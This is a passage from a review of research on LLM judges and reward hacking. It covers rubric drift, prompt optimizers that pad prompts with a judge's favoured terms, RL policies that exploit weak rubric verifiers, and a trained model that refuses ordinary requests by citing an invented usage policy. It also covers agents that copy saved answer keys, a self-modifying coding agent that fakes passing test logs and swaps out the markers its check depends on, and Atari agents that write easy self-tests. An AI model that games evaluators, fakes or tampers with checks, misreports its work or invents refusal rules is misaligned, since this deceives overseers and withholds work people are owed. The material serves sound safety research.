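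| Quality judged | Benchmark | Other domain | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy in the other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world requests | 0.728 → 0.738 | 0.619 → 0.604 |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.738 | 0.591 → 0.582 |
| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 0.686 → 0.722 | 0.826 → 0.850 |
| Harmlessness | Anthropic hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.687 | 0.698 → 0.651 |

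Benchmark accuracy rose in every row, so a developer who saw only that column would have approved all the edits. In the other domain, accuracy fell in three rows and rose in one. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 0.7 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the two small falls in helpfulness may be noise. The fall from 0.698 to 0.651 is less likely to be noise, and it is the only one of the four changes that counts as drift with a margin $\tau$ of two points.

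The effects also varied between judges. Ding and colleagues gave the same optimized rubrics to two other models without further tuning. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 0.731 to 0.812 on RMB but fell by two to four points in the other three cases. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy outside the benchmarks changed by at most one point. So optimizing for a benchmark doesn't always damage a judge elsewhere, but a better benchmark score doesn't rule out such damage.

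The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether data from the other domain influenced these optimized rubrics. According to one appendix, the benchmark-only search used no data from that domain. According to another, every method chose its final rubric by a common rule that took both domains into account. If the second account is right, the falls may be larger than ordinary calibration would cause.

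When the researchers deliberately designed edits to harm the judge in the other domain, accuracy there fell much further, by up to 27.9 points, yet the edited rubrics still passed validation on the benchmark. In blind comparisons, human raters and two language models tended to prefer these rubrics to the originals. Each comparison had only 30 evaluations, so these preferences are rough estimates, but they give little reason to expect that a reviewer would catch drift by reading the rubric.

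### Why rewording can move a judge that ignores a reversal

These findings seem to conflict. Modest changes in wording can alter a judge's accuracy in a whole domain, yet a judge often gives the same verdict when its criterion is reversed.

A judge can fail to apply most of what a rubric edit requires and still drift, partly because drift requires few changed verdicts. To lower accuracy from 0.698 to 0.651 on 1,000 pairs, an edit needs to turn a net 47 correct verdicts into wrong ones. In the reversal experiment, the apparently unresponsive judge changed 168 of its 1,000 verdicts on Gemma's answers.

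The changes are likely to come in close cases, where the rubric doesn't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list several criteria without explaining what to do when they conflict. Suppose one reply is safer and the other is more concise. If the rubric doesn't give weights for these criteria, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs them. A small change in emphasis can then reverse the verdict without contradicting the rubric.

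In an example from Ding and colleagues, a user asks how a startup founder at a party might mention helping businesses with online publicity. One reply offers a single introduction, and the other offers several with comments on tone. Under the original rubric, which mentions depth and level of detail, the judge preferred the fuller reply, in agreement with the reference label. One of the deliberately directed rubrics adds a rule favoring replies that get straight to the point, and under it the judge preferred the single introduction. The new rule led to the wrong choice for this request, though many people would consider it sensible.

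A judge can also respond to features of a rubric that should make no difference. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on grading scales but kept the description of each level, so the description of the best work might appear next to a 1 instead of a 5. A judge that relied on the descriptions would choose the same level as before. With the scores converted back, agreement had not improved in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased criteria without changing their meaning. Grading methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more than methods that adjusted the scores afterwards.

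An edit to one criterion can also change how the judge grades others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it assesses at the same time, even when the answer is the same. An optimizer that adds a seemingly harmless rule about tone might therefore change the grades for accuracy.

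*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) treats this problem as separate from known biases such as a preference for longer answers.

Ignoring a relevant change and reacting to an irrelevant one are therefore separate faults, and a judge can have both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure them separately. For a judge $J$ and an item $x$, they define

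$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x_{\text{same}})], \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \ne J(x_{\text{diff}})]$$

where $x_{\text{same}}$ is an edited version of the item that deserves the same verdict and $x_{\text{diff}}$ is one that deserves a different verdict. A good judge scores high on both. A constant judge has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores. The researchers prove that neither number limits the other.

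One study tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. One edit changed a claim about a single river basin into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges were set to be at least 90% stable under irrelevant edits. Their stability averaged 94.5%, but they responded to only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

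Chen and colleagues edited the items, not the criterion, but the same two measures could apply to rubric edits. Reversing a criterion would test $R$, and paraphrasing it would test $S$. The choice of judges may also explain part of the apparent conflict, since Bagaria and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and Ding and colleagues used a newer one with 14 billion. Running the reversal test on the newer model would show how much of the difference is due to the judge.

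## How prompts and models learn to please a fixed judge

A judge that responds to irrelevant features gives some wrong grades in any evaluation. In task optimization, where the judge stays fixed, producing those features can also become a way to raise the score. An optimizer can write them into the prompt of the system being judged, or training can build them into a model's weights.

### Matching the judge's vocabulary

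In Wahi's compliance suites, an agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks the rules, quotes the offending passage and explains the problem. An LLM judge then compares the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. Wahi found that this judge gave great weight to particular words. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected because the contractor did not control whether the target was met, and the reviewer because a services agreement was the wrong type of contract for it. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

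The optimizer exploited this preference by editing the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favored terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to camouflage, but some of it may have been deserved. If the judge had been failing correct explanations because they lacked a phrase, as it did with the revenue target, adding the phrase would have let them pass. A human would have to grade the explanations before and after the edit to separate the two effects.

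The two percentages are also hard to compare. Each compliance suite has at most 19 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% can only be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless the rates pool several suites, they must come from different sets of cases. The gain was probably large, but its size is therefore uncertain.

Wahi says that nothing in the edit history pointed the optimizer towards the judge's preference for certain words. But in the loop as described, the model that diagnoses errors reads the failed cases together with the judge's verdicts. Several failures over a missing phrase would be a strong hint, so the optimizer may not have had to search much to find the preference.

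The safeguards can have the same problem. In Wahi's system, another language model, called the Teacher, grades each edit before it takes effect. If the Teacher rejects an edit, the optimizer can revise it up to three times, with the Teacher's earlier objections still in its context. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to the Teacher.

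### Prompts that are stricter than the task

Optimizers can also fit a prompt too closely to checks that an ordinary program performs. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this prompt hacking in *PrefPO*. Their test set contains 148 writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter. They chose requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. The optimizer had to reword each request so that the model would follow the rules more reliably.

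TextGrad often did this by tightening the rules. It changed one requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65, and in other prompts it banned words that the original request allowed. In each round of PrefPO, the researchers' own optimizer, one model compares the outputs of two prompts and explains which better meets the criteria, without seeing the prompts. A second model then rewrites the losing prompt.

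Singhal and colleagues counted the hacks by asking GPT-4.1 whether each prompt added restrictions beyond the criteria and taking the majority of three votes. They also tested a version of PrefPO instructed to make minimal changes.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Average length (original = 1) | Flag rate expected from length alone | Passed all 20 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | 12.8% | |
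| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 26% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 | 47% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 | 87% | 84.5% |

In the first row, GPT-4.1 flagged about one in eight of the original prompts. No optimizer had changed these prompts, so the flags are false positives, and the judge's other flags may include some too. One flagged prompt asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the answer should be in English. The judge treated the language requirement as an unnecessary restriction because no criterion mentioned language.

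Singhal and colleagues advise readers to rely on the differences between the rates rather than the rates themselves. If the judge wrongly flags 12.8% of hack-free prompts of every kind and catches every real hack, the true rates are about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO, a wider gap than reported.

But the false-alarm rate probably depends on length, because the judge has to check every line for added restrictions. The table's fourth column shows the rate that would result if every stretch of text as long as an original prompt had the same 12.8% chance of setting off a false alarm. This crude calculation, which uses average lengths across all the candidate prompts, comes close to the observed rate for TextGrad. The match doesn't prove that the flags were false, since "exactly 65" is plainly stricter than "at least 50", but it does mean that the comparison needs human labels for long prompts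 as well as short ones. The judge's three votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

The definition of hacking is also broad. In one worked example from the judge's instructions, capping an answer at 150 words when the limit is 200 counts as a hack. A 150-word answer meets that limit, and many engineers would call the lower cap a sensible safety margin. The researchers object that such rules restrict the model unnecessarily and can make its answers worse in ways the checks don't measure. That concern is reasonable, but it differs from the vocabulary case, in which the judge passed explanations because of their wording.

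Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that PrefPO's rate is lower because it rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives changes fewer chances to build up. A simpler explanation is that PrefPO adds less text, which would also explain why the version that makes minimal changes has an even lower rate.

### Exploits in plain English

An optimizer that can only edit a prompt has to put its exploit into words. Suppose a reward favors agreeing with users who trust the system's advice, even when those users are wrong. A model trained on that reward can learn to do this without ever describing it, but a prompt optimizer has to add an instruction about which users to agree with, which a reviewer can find and delete. In experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, GEPA's prompts usually stated the exploit, and deleting the relevant instructions reduced the gaming.

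Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal the problem, though. If the model already shows the unwanted behavior, the prompt doesn't need to mention it. A leftover rule about tone or layout can also bring back some of the behavior after the main instruction is removed. And optimizers don't always write normal English. Singhal and colleagues cite an earlier method, RLPrompt, whose prompts were effective but ungrammatical, and others that found odd phrases that raised scores for no obvious reason.

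Long prompts are hard to review even when each sentence is clear. TextGrad turned one short writing request into a prompt of 4,002 characters, and on some reasoning tasks its prompts reached about 10,000 characters. In one study, 16 researchers and engineers who regularly wrote and reviewed prompts at work rated a sample of optimized prompts for readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance. Their ratings hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17).

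Exploits are hardest to spot when they look like good practice. The edited prompt in the compliance case included an instruction to explain violations in standard terminology, which a legal department might well want. A reader could recognize the instruction as an exploit only by knowing that the judge was rewarding the terminology itself.

### Reinforcement learning on rubric scores

Reinforcement learning leaves no edited text to review. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and an LLM judge called the verifier marked each criterion as met or not.

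Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

All the weights in this study were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for warning about a drug interaction and explaining it, and 2 for recommending a follow-up visit. An answer that names the diagnosis and mentions the interaction without explaining it deserves 0.5. A verifier that accepts the unexplained warning gives it 0.8.

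The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the other answers in the group name the diagnosis and recommend the visit but don't mention the interaction. The judge correctly gives them 0.7, and the model learns to write more unexplained warnings.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, once each in two subjects. Everything else about the training was the same. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore came from how the judges applied the rubric rather than from the rubric itself.

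| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The last column is the researchers' measure of exploitation. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training under the weak verifier, while under the strong one it showed no upward trend but never fell to zero.

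The level of this measure is harder to interpret than its rise. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, yet the panel rejected 39% of the first new credits. Part of that difference would arise without learning, because a verifier's mistakes appear and disappear as the answers vary, and each one that reappears counts as a new credit. The later rise could also partly reflect a shortage of real improvements. The better evidence of exploitation is that the weak verifier's score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which random mistakes would not cause.

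The medical models showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

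Across the four runs, the verifiers gave 53,447 credits that the panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer implied but did not state, or a claim without the support the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

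The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to a basic limitation in rubric grading. It may also reflect the rubrics, since both verifiers graded the same compound criteria. The grading instructions already required the verifier to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. But accepting one part out of two was still the most common error, at 32.9% of the total, so a clearer instruction alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

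Running three expensive models throughout training is often impractical, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They put the rubric $C$ into the model's prompt, had it write answers $o$ to each question $x$, and then calculated how likely the model $\pi$ would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

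$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

A gap close to zero means that the model writes much as it would with the rubric in view. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise and then level off will often correlate this well, so the timing is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training verifier's score always peaked at or near the end, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

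### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a verifier that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers, because the rubric may omit things that matter. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of strong judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. Because only the rubric changed, a reversal in the panel's preference would point to the rubric as the cause.

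For the medical model trained with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The judges without a rubric preferred the original model in all four runs. The trained model did best in science with the strong verifier, where it won 37.6% of comparisons. The stronger verifier roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science.

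The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those rewards made up 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and fault criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

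The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric are still language models. The well-known preference of such judges for long answers can't explain the result, because here they preferred the shorter ones. They may have put more weight on brevity than a patient or doctor would, but that would not explain the fall in factual correctness.

The result also limits what the earlier checks can show. The medical model trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76.1% of its weight on things an answer should contain. The self-internalization gap has a similar limitation, since a model can fully internalize an incomplete rubric. In the same medical run, the gap was still closing at the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred an earlier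 version of the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubrics as the model changes, but leave these for future work. Developers can also repair rubrics before training begins.

### Planting a known bias

Studies like this can't observe true quality, and the judges they use in its place may share the verifier's faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around part of this problem by planting a fault of their own. They write a judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$ as

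$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the total effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking is then a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. The equation is not a discovery about judges, because one can always write a score as the truth plus whatever is left over. It is useful because it separates noise from bias, which a model can learn to increase.

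Nobody can observe $B$ directly in a real judge, so the researchers gave every answer a rubric score from one judge and added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, a particular layout, a blessing, and the model's praise of its own answer. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the model in training was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The researchers tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine, which made eight runs.

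Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The model never learned to use blessings on VerInstruct or the special layout on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare in its answers for training to reinforce them. In the other six, hacking began at very different times:

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
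| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and failed answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, hacking started earlier in runs with a higher ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often each feature appeared at the start of training.

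Once hacking began, the rewarded feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which was also harder for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. A larger bonus made hacking start sooner, but it did not make the layout easier to learn. Use of the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

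The effect on the model's real abilities varied. On a separate test of following instructions, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. The three models that had learned to hack scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model. In medicine, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for specific words or blessings, the score still rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1.

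A general benchmark graded by an LLM could miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, the model that had learned to praise its answers to VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences they planted.

They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the questions, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early answers with late ones, it found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. However, each run had a single planted fault and a fixed bonus, while a real judge's faults overlap.

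The main limitation is that the "clean" score is only a proxy for true quality. The planted bias is known exactly, but the clean score also comes from an LLM judge, with whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B already had.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural response to weak judges being easy to exploit is to let the judge reason before it answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested this in a controlled comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge, which gave answers to a wide range of requests a score from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

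Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning. If the gold score is $s$ and the small judge's score is $\hat s$, the reward in that second stage was

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the small judge gives no valid score} \\ 1 - \dfrac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

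This is judge calibration applied to a model's weights, and the formula avoids the flaw that let the emptied rubric win in Wahi's loop. The worst readable score earns 0, so an unreadable answer always earns less than a wrong one. Before this stage, 5% to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a test set of 738 examples. A developer comparing them only on agreement would have had little reason to choose the slower reasoning judges.

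Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. They did not penalize the models for moving away from their original versions, because a penalty had not improved the results. The models trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of overoptimization, in which the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's began to fall. Those trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from both judges. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to far higher gold-judge scores than training with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge.

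The researchers read the answers and found that the success came partly from deception. The model trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented usage policy, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 gave such answers high scores. GPT-4.1 is the usual judge for the second version of Arena-Hard and played no part in the training. In that benchmark's creative writing section, the trained model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

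The similar agreement scores did not predict any of this. The test answers came from other models and were not optimized to score well with these judges, so the test could not measure how a judge would handle answers from a model trained to raise its score. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use as a reward.

One interpretation of the results is that reasoning made the small judges more faithful copies of the gold judge, including its weaknesses. Two further tests support this interpretation. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's written reasoning did not produce the same strong results, and neither did non-reasoning judges given rubrics written by the gold judge. A model rewarded by a faithful copy could find the gold judge's weaknesses without training against the gold judge itself.

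The experiment's design made this easy to overlook. As in Gao and colleagues' work on reward models, the researchers had defined quality as the gold judge's score, so the deceptive model counted as a success, and the problem was visible only in its answers. The gold judge's instructions even included a rule against answers designed to win high scores, which the researchers had added because models in early trials tended to produce such answers.

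## When a system writes or alters its own tests

A model that trains against a fixed judge can learn what the judge rewards and exploit its existing errors, but it cannot change the judge's prompt, labels or harness. Some systems can open the files that hold the expected answers, edit the records that a check depends on, or write the tests that determine whether their next version is kept. A system that controls its evaluator can add new errors, for instance by choosing tests so easy that almost anything passes.

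### Reading the answer key

In some of Wahi's early runs, the agents that reviewed contracts could open files, and their working folders still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents found these files and copied from them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly.

Wahi later deleted the saved results, removed the file tools and ran the same six suites again:

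| Suite | Cases | With saved answers in reach | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

Across the six suites, the clean runs passed 88 of 127 cases, while the earlier runs passed all 127. The perfect scores also didn't show where the agents needed work, since the weakest suite had the same score as the strongest.

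Copying may not account for all 39 cases, because agents in the clean runs had neither the file tools nor the answers. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file the agent could no longer open. If the published figures include failures like these, they understate how well the agents could do without copying.

The suite's author had mistakenly given one of the 47 cases a nonsensical expected answer. The agents passed that case, which exposed the copying, since no honest agent would produce that answer.

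In an optimization loop, copied answers would inflate the score and could also prevent harmful edits from being rejected. Wahi's acceptance gate keeps an edit if the pass rate is no lower than before. When every version scores 100%, the gate keeps any edit that leaves the copying intact, no matter how badly the agent would then review a contract without the copied answers.

### Removing the evidence that a check needs

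Copying answers doesn't change the evaluator, but *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an agent disabled part of its evaluator. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions of a coding agent, picks one, lets it edit its own code, and scores the result. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same.

When the record of its work grew very long, this model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when none had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, these invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

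The researchers then asked the system to correct this behavior. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks and averaged the results. A version earned up to one point for a log without invented tool use, and only then could it earn the second point, for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated the log.

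In a run of 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting tool results that did not come from a real call. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool use, but the check relied on the markers and could no longer detect it. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which makes it look like routine cleanup.

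This is closer to tampering than the rubric deletion was, because the agent corrupted the information its reward depended on. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that it cheated this way more often when they didn't. But hiding the code could not protect the check completely, because the agent could edit the file that the markers came from.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which stores every change and the version it came from. A search that returned the highest-scoring version would have returned the one with the disabled check.

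The same system produced more convincing gains when its tests came from outside the system. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that in the main experiment, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The resulting agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that had only learned to exploit SWE-bench's tests would have been unlikely to improve on Polyglot.

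### Atari agents with their own test files

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their own tests from the start. Each agent is a language model that tries to improve a policy, the program that chooses each move in an Atari game. It starts with a weak policy and an initial set of tests, each in its own file, and has ten rounds to improve them. In each round it reads the current code, the test results and any earlier accept or reject decisions, then submits a new version of both files.

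The agent's own tests give a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests that the policy passes. The researchers measured actual performance by having the final policy play 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games also behaved differently from the ones available to the agent, for example by repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

Guo and colleagues list three ways an agent can make its tests easier: testing easier situations, lowering the threshold for a pass, and concentrating on narrow cases that differ from real play. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If every test started with the ball directly above the paddle, a policy that could barely move the paddle would pass.

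The researchers first ran seven models on five games without any protection. In all 35 combinations, the final self-score was at least 0.70, but no policy reached the human reference score for its game, and fifteen scored below random play. Six of those fifteen were in Pong, where they lost by the maximum of 21 points, only slightly worse than random play, which loses by 20.7. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 in every game. Its Breakout policies averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human reference. In Seaquest it scored 0, compared with 68.4 for random play.

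The gap in the final scores doesn't prove that the agents made their tests easier. A policy can pass many sensible tests and still play badly, so a self-score of 1.00 doesn't mean that the agent believed it had mastered the game. The agents also had no way to test for the hidden changes in the games.

Changes in the hidden-game score during a run are better evidence that the tests missed something important. In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a policy that scored 17.6 in the hidden games. Later edits cut this to 7.5, then raised it to 18.1, and the run ended at 12.2. The self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the tests did not detect the loss of more than half of the policy's points. Guo and colleagues distinguish losing a good policy, as happened here, from never finding one, which was common in Pong.

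### Six rules for accepting an edit

The researchers then compared six ways of deciding which versions to keep:

- **No protection.** The agent's edits go through.
- **No weaker tests.** The agent may change its tests only to make them stricter.
- **Trivial baseline.** The new policy has to beat a very simple one on the agent's tests.
- **Own tests with rollback.** The agent's tests decide, and the harness restores the previous policy and tests after a rejection.
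- **Sealed audit.** The harness compares the new policy with the current one in hidden games.
- **Audit with scores shown.** The harness runs the same audit but reveals the numbers to the agent.

The audit games are separate from the agent's tests and from the games that determine the final result. Write $b$ for the current policy's audit score and $c$ for the new one's. The harness accepts the new version if

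$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ is a fixed allowance and $\rho$ a percentage allowance for small losses. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted its edit. Ten rounds of yes-or-no answers give it at most ten bits of information about the audit, too little to reconstruct the hidden games.

The next table gives the final Breakout scores in the hidden evaluation. Each entry is the average of three runs, followed by half the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

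| Model | No protection | No weaker tests | Trivial baseline | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit with scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
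| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

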